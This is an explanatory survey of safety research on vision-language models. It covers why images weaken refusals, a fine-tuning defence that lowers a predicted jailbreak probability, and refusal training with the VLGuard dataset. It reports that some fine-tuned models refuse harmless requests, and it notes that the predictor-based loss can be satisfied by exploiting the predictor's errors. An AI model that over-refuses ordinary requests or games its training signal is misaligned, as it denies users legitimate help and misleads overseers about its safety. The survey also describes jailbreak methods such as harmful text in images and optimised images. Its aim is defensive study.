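# Safety Fine-Tuning of Multimodal Models Against Jailbreaks, and the Limits of Minimising Jailbreak Probability

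## Multimodal models, jailbreaks and safety fine-tuning

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. Most multimodal safety research concerns vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce such material anyway. Images have proved effective for jailbreaking, since models that refuse a written request have answered it when part of it was moved into an image.

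Safety fine-tuning trains a model further to make harmful responses rarer. Some methods train the model on examples of refusals, while others reduce an estimate of the probability that a given input will produce a harmful answer. Which kind should help depends partly on why images weaken refusals, which researchers have disagreed about since 2024.

### How a vision-language model works

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A projection layer, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and words as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every layer it computes intermediate vectors called hidden states, which researchers inspect to find out what information about the input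 the model has encoded.

Developers usually start from a finished language model and add vision in two stages, which Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, write out formally. During pretraining the image encoder and the language model stay fixed and only the projection layer learns, from images with captions. Training lowers the loss

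$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log P_{\Theta}\big(X_a \mid f_W(H_v)\big)$$

where $H_v$ is the encoder's output for the image, $f_W$ is the projection layer, and $P_{\Theta}$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the correct caption $X_a$. The more probable the caption, the lower the loss. Visual instruction tuning comes next. It uses the same kind of loss on instructions about images and their answers, and at this stage the language model's own parameters usually change too.

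Visual instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given inputs. Full fine-tuning updates all the parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which takes far fewer computing resources.

The language model has usually already had safety training. Its developers have trained it on example refusals, or on the answers people preferred when comparing its outputs. Ideally, it then refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one; refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Nearly all of this training uses text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that harmful multimodal examples are harder to collect. A vision-language model therefore mostly inherits its refusals from the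 language model inside it.

### Attacks and how researchers count them

The simplest attack through an image puts the harmful text in the picture, so that the typed part of the request looks innocuous. FigStep is a benchmark of 500 such pictures. Other attacks pair a request with an image related to its subject, often one made by an image generator. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 test items in 13 scenarios and uses generated pictures, pictures of text, and combinations of the two. None of these attacks requires access to the model's internals.

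In a pixel attack, a search procedure adjusts an image, starting from random noise or a harmless photograph, until a harmful answer becomes likely. The basic form of this search needs the model's gradients, which only someone with a copy of the model can compute. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which a single optimised image worked as a jailbreak for many different requests.

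The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate: the share of test inputs, or of sampled responses, that a judge counts as harmful. For $N$ test inputs with one response $y_i$ each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{J(y_i) = \text{harmful}\}$$

where the judge $J$ may be a rule, a person or another model. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, mainly use a rule under which an attack succeeds if the response contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. A useless or evasive reply therefore counts as a success. Other groups use a classifier model, and the two kinds of judge often disagree.

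Rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the model and the benchmark match. On FigStep, Zong and colleagues report 90.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model common in this literature, while Guo and colleagues report 65.6%.

### The case for forgetting

Zong and colleagues argue that visual instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to talk about pictures, makes it forget some of its safety training. They tested this without pictures, by giving the same text requests to Vicuna, a chat model, and to LLaVA-1.5, which uses Vicuna as its language model. Some of the requests came from XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look harmful.

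In the versions with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna answered 19 of the harmful requests (9.5%) and LLaVA answered 53 (26.5%). The sampling temperature was 0, a setting meant to give the same answer every time, so these percentages are shares of prompts and don't measure how results vary over repeated tries. Both models received the same text, so the natural explanation for the gap is that tuning changed the parameters.

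Zong and colleagues tested whether bad training data had caused the damage. They removed 247 examples from LLaVA's training set that Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, had flagged as unsafe. When they trained the model again, the rate fell only to 22.5%, or 45 requests. They take this as evidence that tuning weakens safety even when the data are clean.

I would not lean on the 22.5% alone, and two other results from the same experiment complicate it.

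The effect was smaller in the 13-billion-parameter models. The rates were 5.5% for Vicuna, 10.0% for LLaVA and 6.5% for LLaVA after the cleaning, which leaves the cleaned model two requests above its base. LLaVA-7B also answered more of the harmless requests than Vicuna did, 91.2% against 74.0%, so tuning may have made it more likely to answer in general. Llama Guard, the classifier used for the cleaning, misses some harmful text, as the paper acknowledges, and whatever it missed stayed in the "clean" set.

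In the same experiment, the LoRA version of LLaVA-7B answered 31.0% of the harmful requests before the cleaning, more than the fully fine-tuned version. After the cleaning, it answered 21.5%, about the same as the fully fine-tuned version. Zong and colleagues suspect that LoRA picks up a small number of harmful examples more readily than full fine-tuning does.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They filtered harmful text and images out of LLaVA's training data, then used the rest to add vision to LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a model with extensive safety training. With a newer version of Llama Guard as the judge, the average success rate on two sets of text-only attacks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the model's performance on general language tasks barely changed. The filtering again relied on classifiers,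 which may have missed a few harmful examples, but those are unlikely to explain a 44-point rise.

The size of the loss probably depends on how much safety training the original language model had. Zong and colleagues tested models on AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful instructions, and found that Vicuna answered 3.28% of them, while LLaVA-7B, which is built on it, answered 6.45%. Llama-2 Chat, which had more safety training than Vicuna, answered 0%, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2 Chat, answered 19.04%. The comparison is only suggestive because the two vision-language models also differ in training data and method.

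### The case against the image itself

Guo and colleagues reject the forgetting account. They argue that the language model's safety training largely survives tuning, but that adding an image disables it. They gave three vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, safe and unsafe instructions from Zong and colleagues' VLGuard dataset. VLGuard suits this test because it pairs each safe image with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so the image alone does not indicate whether the instruction is safe.

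They then plotted the last layer's hidden states in two dimensions under three conditions. In the original language model, safe and unsafe instructions formed clearly separate groups. In the tuned language model, the separation mostly remained when the input was still only text, but the groups mixed when the image was added.

The plots are weaker evidence than they look. They use t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so mixing in a plot does not prove that the information has gone. Guo and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over all tokens, including the image tokens. A safe and an unsafe instruction can share the same image, whose tokens then pull the two averages together, so the averaging alone could cause some of the mixing.

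A model can separate harmful requests from safe ones in its hidden states and still answer the harmful ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which appears in both papers, kept safe and unsafe text mostly apart in its hidden states, yet it answered nearly three times as many harmful XSTest requests as Vicuna. These findings are compatible, because tuning can weaken the link between that separation and refusal, and an image can then make the separation less clear as well. The plots give no reason to think that forgetting is harmless, and an experiment without images cannot measure the effect of an image.

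A result from Lee and colleagues fits this combined view. Earlier research had found that layers 6 to 14 matter most for recognising harmful requests. Lee and colleagues froze those layers while adding vision, so that tuning could not overwrite them. Safety improved mainly on text-only tests and only modestly on tests with images. Freezing the upper layers, which tuning had changed more, did not prevent the decline in safety. Protecting the old safety training thus seems to help with the text requests it was made for, but to leave much of the image problem unsolved.

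### What later work added

Two papers from 2025 give stronger evidence for the image explanation. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a measurement instead of plots. They trained linear classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests using the hidden state at the last token, which avoids the averaging problem. For the text-only version of each request, they replaced the picture with a written caption to keep the content roughly the same. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, the classifiers were about 90% accurate on text and about 65% accurate with images, compared with 50% for guessing.

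The errors leaned one way. When Zou and colleagues applied a classifier trained on text to requests with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe ones safe. To measure the drift they defined two vectors at each layer:

$$s = \bar h_{\text{text, safe}} - \bar h_{\text{text, unsafe}}, \qquad m = \bar h_{\text{image, unsafe}} - \bar h_{\text{text, unsafe}}$$

Here $\bar h$ is an average hidden state, $s$ points from unsafe towards safe, and $m$ is the shift caused by replacing the caption with the picture. The attack success rate rises with the cosine of the angle between $m$ and $s$. That alone is a correlation, but Zou and colleagues also subtracted the part of the shift that lies along $s$ while the model was running, and refusals recovered without retraining. Since the model could still refuse, forgetting cannot fully explain the lost refusals.

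Yang and colleagues traced the problem back to pretraining. Across five models, those whose image vectors lay further from their text vectors gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. Five models are very few, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Their intervention carries more weight. They added a term to the pretraining loss that penalises the distance between image and text vectors,

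$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is the average squared distance between every image token and every text token, and $\alpha$ keeps the two terms at a similar size. The unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5 fell by up to 16.3%, with no safety examples in the training at all. The language model is frozen during pretraining and cannot forget anything there, so at least part of the weakness has a source other than forgetting.

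All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models and got different results. They combined 472 harmful requests with different kinds of image, and GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. In some conditions they replaced the harmful request with a fixed, neutral question about the activity shown, so that any harm had to come from the image.

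| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, harmful image | Neutral text, harmful image | Neutral text, harmful words in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
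| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

For seven of the ten models, adding a harmful image to a harmful written request changed the refusal rate by five percentage points or less. The rate still fell by more than ten points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, and it rose by ten for Qwen3-VL-2B. The earlier finding that almost any picture makes a model less likely to refuse no longer holds in general, at least for blatantly harmful requests. Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse in text, and the results might differ for borderline requests.

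Models are now weakest against harm conveyed only by the picture. With the neutral question, refusal rates for harmful images ranged from 10.4% to 93.4%. Every model refused more often when the image contained harmful words, which appear to trigger the refusals. However, the judge recorded only refusal or compliance, so even a bland description of the picture counts as compliance, and these figures do not measure how often models gave harmful answers.

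Li and colleagues also looked for the individual neurons behind refusals. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and checked whether this made refusal less likely than doing the same to control neurons. For text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, and switching these off cut refusals of harmful written requests by 43 points on average. For images, they found zero to nine, with no consistent effect on new data.

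Two other papers from 2026 seem to disagree with Li and colleagues, who did not find a compact set of neurons specific to images, but the conflict is smaller than it first appears. *SafeNexus* (2026) describes safety neurons common to all types of input, and masking them weakened the tested model's defences for every type. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) finds a moderate overlap between the neurons for image risks and those for text risks. When Li and colleagues switched off their text neurons, refusals of harmful images under the neutral question also fell, by about 20 points on average, so refusing images does seem to rely on the text neurons.

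D'Incà and colleagues help explain why that mechanism works unevenly. In Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, they computed the direction in the hidden states that separates refused from accepted text. Safe and unsafe images fell in nearly the same place along it, but separated once the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for plain, randomly coloured images. The hidden states therefore did encode harm, but a large component shared by all images obscured it. In Gemma 3 that component pointed towards refusal, whereas Zou and colleagues had found a shift towards "safe" in older models. An image may therefore make one model too lax and another too strict.

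Researchers still disagree about whether the remedy needs harmful images in the training data. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only refusals, FigStep's success rate fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Li and colleagues likewise expect that developers will have to train on the visual side directly. D'Incà and colleagues instead strengthened the text refusal direction while the model was running, using no multimodal safety data, and reported 59.4% more refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL. Their method doesn't change the parameters, so it shows that these models contain a usable signal, but not that text-only fine-tuning would make use of it.

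## Training down an estimated jailbreak probability

The methods of Zou and colleagues and of D'Incà and colleagues adjust a model's hidden states while it is running, without changing its parameters. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict from the hidden states how likely an input is to produce a harmful answer, then fine-tuned the model's parameters to lower that prediction. The fine-tuning needs no example refusals.

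The researchers, most of them at the 360 AI Security Lab in China, tested this on one model, MiniGPT-4 from 2023. The share of harmful responses to ordinary harmful requests fell from 51.54% to 19.07%, with little loss of general ability. The strength of this result depends on the quantity they estimated, the predictor they used, and a fairly narrow test.

### Jailbreak probability and its estimate

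A model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Xu and colleagues used a collection of requests that Zhou and colleagues had merged from the published sets AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. They paired every request with the same photograph of a panda and sampled 40 responses from MiniGPT-4 for each. The number of harmful responses per request ranged from 0 to 40, and only 11 requests produced none. A yes-or-no label for each request would lose most of that variation.

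They therefore define the jailbreak probability of an input $X$ for a model $M$ as a limit:

$$P_X^M = \lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th response sampled from $M$, and $C(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge counts the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. The judge was GPT-4, prompted with OpenAI's usage policies and the response, but not the request, to label the response safe or unsafe.

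The jailbreak probability depends on the input, the model, the sampling settings and the judge. At temperature 0, it can only be 0 or 1. If the judge makes systematic errors, more sampling will not remove them from the estimate.

Nobody can sample forever, so the working quantity is the share of harmful responses among $n$ samples:

$$\hat p_X^M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(y_i), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat p_X^M] = P_X^M, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_X^M) = \frac{P_X^M(1-P_X^M)}{n}$$

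If each of $n$ independent responses has probability $P$ of being judged a jailbreak, the estimate of $P$ from their average has variance $P(1-P)/n$. This variance is largest at $P = 0.5$. With five responses it is then $0.25/5 = 0.05$, which gives a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues checked this on one request, repeating the estimate ten times at each sample size.

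| Responses per estimate | Expected variance at $P = 0.5$ | Expected standard deviation (points) | Measured variance | Lowest and highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 22.4 | 404 | 0% and 80% |
| 20 | 125 | 11.2 | 99 | 30% and 60% |
| 40 | 62.5 | 7.9 | 64.3 | 37.5% and 60% |

The reported averages imply that 316 of the 650 responses (48.6%) were harmful, so $P = 0.5$ is a fair assumption for this request. The measured variances agree with the formula about as well as can be expected from ten repeats. With so few repeats, a measured variance could easily fall anywhere from about a quarter of the expected value to nearly double it.

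Five responses are too few for a reliable estimate. At least one of the ten estimates was 0% for a request that produced harmful text about half the time. Halving the typical error takes four times as many responses.

Twenty responses are too few to measure jailbreak probabilities near zero. The smallest nonzero estimate they can give is 5%, and an input with a true probability of 1% will produce an estimate of exactly 0 about 82% of the time. The estimates can separate an input that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds a tenth of the time, but not one that rarely succeeds from one that never does. This is a problem for a defence that aims for zero, because an attacker who keeps trying can exploit a small probability.

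### The predictor

Sampling takes a lot of compute; generating 20 responses for each training request took about four hours on eight A100 processors. The judge's verdicts on sampled text also do not change smoothly with the model's parameters, so a count of harmful responses supplies no gradient and ordinary training cannot reduce it directly.

Xu and colleagues got around both problems with a Jailbreak Probability Prediction Network, a small three-layer network that takes the hidden states for an input and returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained a separate predictor for each of the 40 layers of the language model inside MiniGPT-4, and each predictor takes 5,120 numbers as input.

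The training set had 772 requests, four-fifths of the collection, and the rest served as the test set. For each training request they recorded the hidden states, sampled responses from the model, and used the estimated jailbreak probability as the label. The predictor then learned by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}\big(j_X - \hat p_X\big)^2$$

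where $D$ is the set of training inputs and $j_X$ is the predicted jailbreak probability.

Noisy labels do less damage here than one might expect. For a fixed prediction, the average loss over repeated sampling is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(j_X-\hat p_X)^2\big] = (j_X-P_X)^2 + \frac{P_X(1-P_X)}{n}$$

The second term does not contain $j_X$, so the best prediction is still the true probability, even when each label is based on few responses. In practice, a network trained for 150 epochs on 772 requests can also fit the noise in the labels. Using more responses per label reduces this noise.

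Xu and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within 0.2 of the estimated jailbreak probability for a test request. Predictors trained on 20 or 40 responses per request stayed above 80% accuracy from about the twentieth layer onwards, and some of those trained on 40 passed 90%. Predictors trained on five responses per request stayed below 70% at every layer. Later layers gave more accurate predictions than early ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to later layers being closer to the final output.

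The low score for five responses may come partly from the test labels. If an input's true probability is 0.5, a prediction of exactly 0.5 falls within 0.2 of a label based on five responses only 62.5% of the time. This rises to 96% with 20 responses and 99% with 40.

The tolerance of 0.2 is also wide for this purpose, since a prediction of 0 counts as accurate for a request that produces harmful text one time in five. The high scores show that the predictor can sort inputs into rough bands, which is enough to identify the worst inputs for fine-tuning. But they are little evidence of how accurate it is near zero, where fine-tuning is meant to bring the jailbreak probability.

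The predictor may mostly detect whether the response is about to open as a refusal. Xu and colleagues took requests that failed in all five attempts with the plain photograph and succeeded in all five with an optimised one, and converted the hidden states at successive layers into the words they made most likely. Words of apology ranked high with the plain photograph, and words that introduce a set of instructions ranked high with the optimised one.

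*HSF* (2024), a defence for language models, relied on a similar signal. It found that harmful and harmless queries are separable in the hidden states of safety-trained models, and used a classifier on those states to catch harmful queries before the model answered. This does not change the model, whereas Xu and colleagues used their predictor as a training target.

### The fine-tuning loss

During fine-tuning the predictor stays fixed and the model changes. Writing $H_\theta(X)$ for the hidden states that the model computes with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ for the predictor, the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and zero:

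$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}\big(J(H_\theta(X)) - 0\big)^2$$

Each training step runs a harmful request and its image through the model, computes the predicted jailbreak probability $J$, and backpropagates through the predictor into the model. The gradient for one input is $2J\,\nabla_\theta J$. Other things equal, an input with a predicted probability of 0.8 therefore contributes a gradient four times as large as one at 0.2, and an input already near zero contributes almost nothing.

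This stage is quick because it involves no sampling and no judge. Xu and colleagues updated only the image encoder, making one pass over 100 training requests in about 20 minutes on a single A100.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this loss gives the model no answer to copy. Any hidden state with a low predicted jailbreak probability satisfies it, whether the text that follows is a clear refusal, an evasive remark or nonsense. The loss also doesn't reward the model for staying useful, so usefulness must be measured separately.

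### Results on MiniGPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested the model on four kinds of input, before and after fine-tuning. The first three each paired the held-out requests, about 190 of them, with a different image: the plain panda photograph, an optimised image from earlier research, and an image that Xu and colleagues had optimised using their own predictor. The fourth used FigStep's pictures of harmful text, with requests from SafeBench-Tiny, a reduced version of the SafeBench dataset. They sampled five responses per input, so the rates are best read as shares of responses that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

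| Input | Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 51.54% | 19.07% | 32.47 | 63% |
| Optimised image, earlier method | 63.40% | 22.64% | 40.76 | 64% |
| Optimised image, predictor-based | 79.92% | 16.50% | 63.42 | 79% |
| Text shown in the image | 61.60% | 32.80% | 28.80 | 47% |

The last two columns measure the reduction in different ways. The fall in percentage points is the original rate minus the new one, while the relative reduction is the share of the original harmful responses that disappeared. Xu and colleagues describe their largest decrease as over 60%, which is the fall in points; the relative reduction is 79%. Measured in points, the defence seems to work better against the first kind of optimised image than on unaltered images, but the relative reductions are almost the same.

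The drops are far too large to be sampling noise. There were about 190 requests, and the five answers to each request tend to agree, so each of the first three rates after fine-tuning could be off by up to about six points. The weakest result is on text shown in images, where nearly a third of the responses were still harmful.

The model's general ability barely changed: its score on MM-Vet, which tests multimodal models on ordinary tasks, fell from 19.6 to 18.9. The results for other numbers of requests show that this held only for a small amount of fine-tuning.

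| Requests used in fine-tuning | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 772 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 51.54% | 36.09% | 19.07% | 18.56% | 14.94% |
| Optimised image, earlier method | 63.40% | 40.73% | 22.64% | 14.95% | 7.84% |
| Optimised image, predictor-based | 79.92% | 55.16% | 16.50% | 16.50% | 14.45% |
| MM-Vet score | 19.6 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 13.5 | 8.3 |

When the number of requests increased from 100 to 200, the rate on unaltered images fell by half a point and the MM-Vet score fell by more than five points. With all 772 requests, the model had lost 58% of its original MM-Vet score. A model that can no longer answer ordinary questions will also write fewer usable instructions in response to harmful ones, so some of the later decline in harmful responses may come from lost ability.

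Xu and colleagues recommend 100 requests as the best balance. They based this on results from the test requests, so the headline figures are slightly optimistic. A developer using another model would have to find the stopping point again by measuring both ability and safety.

A second defence from the same group lowered the predicted jailbreak probability by altering the input image instead of the model. Harmful responses fell to 19.54% on unaltered images and to about 15% on both kinds of optimised image, much as with fine-tuning. The harm to ordinary performance was clearer, with the MM-Vet score falling to 9.2, less than half the original. Altering an image can itself harm recognition, but the result also suggests that the predicted probability can often be low even when the model answers a harmless question poorly. The predictor's labels came from harmful requests, so its training did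 not require it to recognise a good answer to a harmless one.

### One photograph in the training data

All the training requests came with the same panda photograph, which matters more than usual because training changed only the image encoder. MiniGPT-4's encoder processes the picture without access to the written request, so the same picture produces the same vectors whatever the user types.

Fine-tuning could therefore only find a new set of vectors for the panda that made harmful compliance look less likely across the training requests as a whole. It could not teach the encoder to treat one request differently from another. The effect should be something like attaching to the picture a standing instruction to be cautious. This is an inference from the design, and the reported experiments did not test it directly. If it is right, a harmful request sent without any image would get the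 same treatment as before, because it never passes through the encoder. A harmless request sent with the panda would get the same push towards caution as a harmful one, but Xu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

Fine-tuning the encoder also cut the success rate of jailbreaks that use text shown in images by nearly half, although the training data contained no such images. At 100 requests, the MM-Vet score stayed about the same, so the fine-tuning did not generally make ordinary answers worse.

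Further evidence suggests that the predictor carries over to new images. When Xu and colleagues used it to optimise pictures other than the panda, jailbreak success rose from 51.13% to 79.92% for randomly chosen photographs and from 61.60% to 81.20% for text in images. They attribute this to the model's responses, which open with the same kinds of refusal or agreement even when the picture is unfamiliar, so the hidden states stay close to those in training.

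The gain was much smaller, from 19.20% to 27.40%, for pictures from VLGuard, where the image relates to the request. This is a reason for caution because newer models are weakest when the picture carries the harm. *MMJailBench* (August 2026), a benchmark that separates the wording of a request from the meaning of the image, finds that both affect vulnerability, as does the interaction between them. In the first three tests, the written requests varied and the pixels were sometimes altered, but the panda picture never supplied part of the harmful idea.

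The test requests were also similar to the training requests, because both came from a random split of one merged collection, and such collections often contain near copies of the same request. Testing on a separately written set would better show how far the improvement generalises.

### Images optimised against the old model

Xu and colleagues do not state that they optimised the attack images again after fine-tuning. If they reused the old images, the two middle rows of the results show how well the fine-tuned model resists images designed for the model before fine-tuning. An attacker with a copy of the fine-tuned model would design images for it instead.

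The figures fit this reading. Before fine-tuning, the predictor-based image had a success rate 28 points higher than the plain photograph. Afterwards, its rate was 16.50%, against 19.07% for the plain photograph. That difference is within the sampling error, so the optimisation no longer had a detectable effect.

Images optimised on MiniGPT-4 had also worked on models with different parameters. The predictor-based image raised the success rate from 19.70% to 39.58% on InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, and from 16.71% to 33.72% on InternLM-VL, but only from 3.91% to 6.49% on Qwen-VL. Since these images can work on other models, their complete failure after 20 minutes of fine-tuning suggests that the encoder's response to them had changed substantially, which gives the defence some support. Only an adaptive attack, re-optimised against the fine-tuned model, could show whether a new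 search would find other images that work as well as the old ones did.

### A predictor fitted to the old model

The predictor learned how the hidden states of the original MiniGPT-4 relate to the behaviour of the original MiniGPT-4. Fine-tuning then changes the model while relying on the same predictor. The difficulty that follows is an inference from the method and not a finding of Xu and colleagues. For one input, the prediction can be split into the model's true jailbreak probability and the predictor's error:

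$$J(H_\theta(X)) = P_X^{M_\theta} + e_\theta(X)$$

Training can lower the estimated jailbreak probability either by lowering the true probability, which is the aim, or by moving the hidden states to where the predictor underestimates it. The loss is the same either way. The predictor's accuracy on test requests is some evidence that its error is moderate on the original model, but the loss doesn't keep the error moderate once training changes the parameters.

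Leaving the language model unchanged reduces this risk because its later layers still turn hidden states into text in the same way. The main danger is then that the new encoder produces hidden states unlike any in the predictor's training data. Applying the same loss to the language model could change how hidden states relate to behaviour, which would make the old predictor less accurate.

The true jailbreak probability fell on MiniGPT-4, according to GPT-4's judgments of the fine-tuned model's actual responses. But going from 100 to 772 requests lowered the success rate on unaltered images only from 19.07% to 14.94%, while general ability collapsed. This is roughly what one would see if further training mostly exploited the predictor's errors, though the encoder may instead have reached the limit of what it can do from its position.

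A straightforward check would be to sample new responses from the fine-tuned model, estimate the probabilities again and compare them with the predictions. If the two no longer matched, one could train a new predictor on the new labels before continuing. Repeating this would make the method much slower, since producing the labels takes hours on eight processors, while fine-tuning takes minutes on one. A filter such as *HSF* avoids this problem because it leaves the underlying model unchanged, although attackers can still look for inputs that the filter misclassifies.

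### From headline result to small-scale study

Xu and colleagues now claim less for the defence than they first did. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Utilizing Jailbreak Probability to Attack and Safeguard Multimodal LLMs*, they named the fine-tuning method Jailbreak-Probability-based Finetuning and said the results indicated "high usability". The current version has a new title and an abstract that describes only the attack. They now call the defence an "exploratory extension" and a "small-scale study", although they still say in the introduction that the findings demonstrate the value of jailbreak probability for safeguarding models. The more modest description suits the experiment, which covered one model and 100 requests.

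Newer models would pose a different problem for the method. MiniGPT-4 gave harmful responses about half the time with no attack at all, so its estimated probabilities covered the whole range and gave the predictor varied examples to learn from. In the same tests, Qwen-VL gave harmful responses 3.91% of the time. At that average, at least 45% of estimates based on 20 responses should be exactly zero, and more if a few requests account for most of the failures. A predictor for such a model would need many more responses per request, or a training set chosen to include more of the inputs on which the model fails.

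## Supervised training on refusal examples

Supervised training on refusal examples is older and more common than the loss Xu and colleagues used, which gives the model no answer to copy. Developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and train the model to reproduce those refusals. For vision-language models, this work starts with VLGuard, a training set that Zong and colleagues published in 2024. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 90.40% of FigStep's pictures of harmful text before training on VLGuard, and none after less than an hour of training.

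Other groups have since repeated the training on newer models. Attack success rates fell again, though not to zero, and some models began to refuse almost every harmless request that looked even slightly risky.

### The VLGuard dataset

VLGuard has 2,000 training images and about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. The images come from five existing collections: personal photographs, hateful memes, political memes, pictures of objects such as weapons and alcohol, and deceptive advertisements. A version of GPT-4 with image input sorted the images into harmful and harmless, then wrote the instructions and answers.

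Each harmful image has one instruction, answered with a refusal that explains what is wrong. Each harmless image has two instructions, an ordinary question with an ordinary answer and a harmful request with a refusal. In one published example, the picture shows a woman watching a musician. The ordinary question is about her facial expression, and the harmful request is for personal details about the people shown.

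The second instruction prevents a model from getting every training example right by judging the image alone. Harmful images, however, are paired only with instructions the model should refuse, so it never sees an acceptable question about, say, a hateful meme. This can lead the model to refuse harmless questions, as a published comparison of MiniGPT-v2 outputs shows. Asked what an image was about, the original model described a woman in a brown dress and sunglasses standing at a window, while the fine-tuned model refused and called the image sexually explicit. VLGuard's scoring counts the description as a successful attack and the refusal as a successful defence.

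GPT-4's harmfulness labels also differ somewhat from a person's. One of the researchers labelled 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's labels, and the two agreed on 81. Of the 50 samples GPT-4 had labelled unsafe, the researcher considered eight safe. If the training labels are about as accurate, some of the refusals train the model to refuse requests that a person would allow.

### The loss, and two ways to apply it

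The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues do not write out a loss, but their mix of data implies one with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(I,q,r)\,\in\, D_{\text{refuse}}} \log P_\theta(r \mid I, q)\;\; -\sum_{(I,q,a)\,\in\, D_{\text{answer}}} \log P_\theta(a \mid I, q)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the instruction, $r$ a refusal and $a$ an ordinary answer. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the whole response, the product of its token probabilities. The first part trains the model to refuse, and the second keeps it answering everything else.

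The loss has no separate weights for refusals and ordinary answers, so the balance between them depends on how many examples of each there are. It also depends on their length, because every token adds a term to the loss. VLGuard's refusals for harmful images average between 64 and 94 words, depending on the category, while its ordinary answers average 37.

For post-hoc training, which starts from a finished model, Zong and colleagues used VLGuard plus 5,000 examples drawn at random from the model's original training data. A quarter of the resulting mixture of about 8,000 examples were refusals. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B for three passes over this mixture took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

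Mixed training adds VLGuard to the full set of visual instruction data and repeats that whole training stage. VLGuard makes up only 0.3% of LLaVA's training data in this setup. This takes far more compute and requires the original data, so it suits developers who are building a new model anyway.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5-7B

Zong and colleagues generated one answer per input by always taking the most likely next token, and scored it with their refusal-phrase rule. VLGuard's own test set has 1,000 images from the same five collections. The suffix attack in the table adds text to the end of a written request.

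| Share of inputs answered (%) | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text shown in images (FigStep) | 90.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful instructions on harmless images (VLGuard) | 87.46 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful images (VLGuard) | 72.62 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Harmful text requests (AdvBench) | 6.45 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| The same requests with a suffix attack | 78.27 | 13.08 | 10.58 |
| Harmful text requests (XSTest) | 26.50 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
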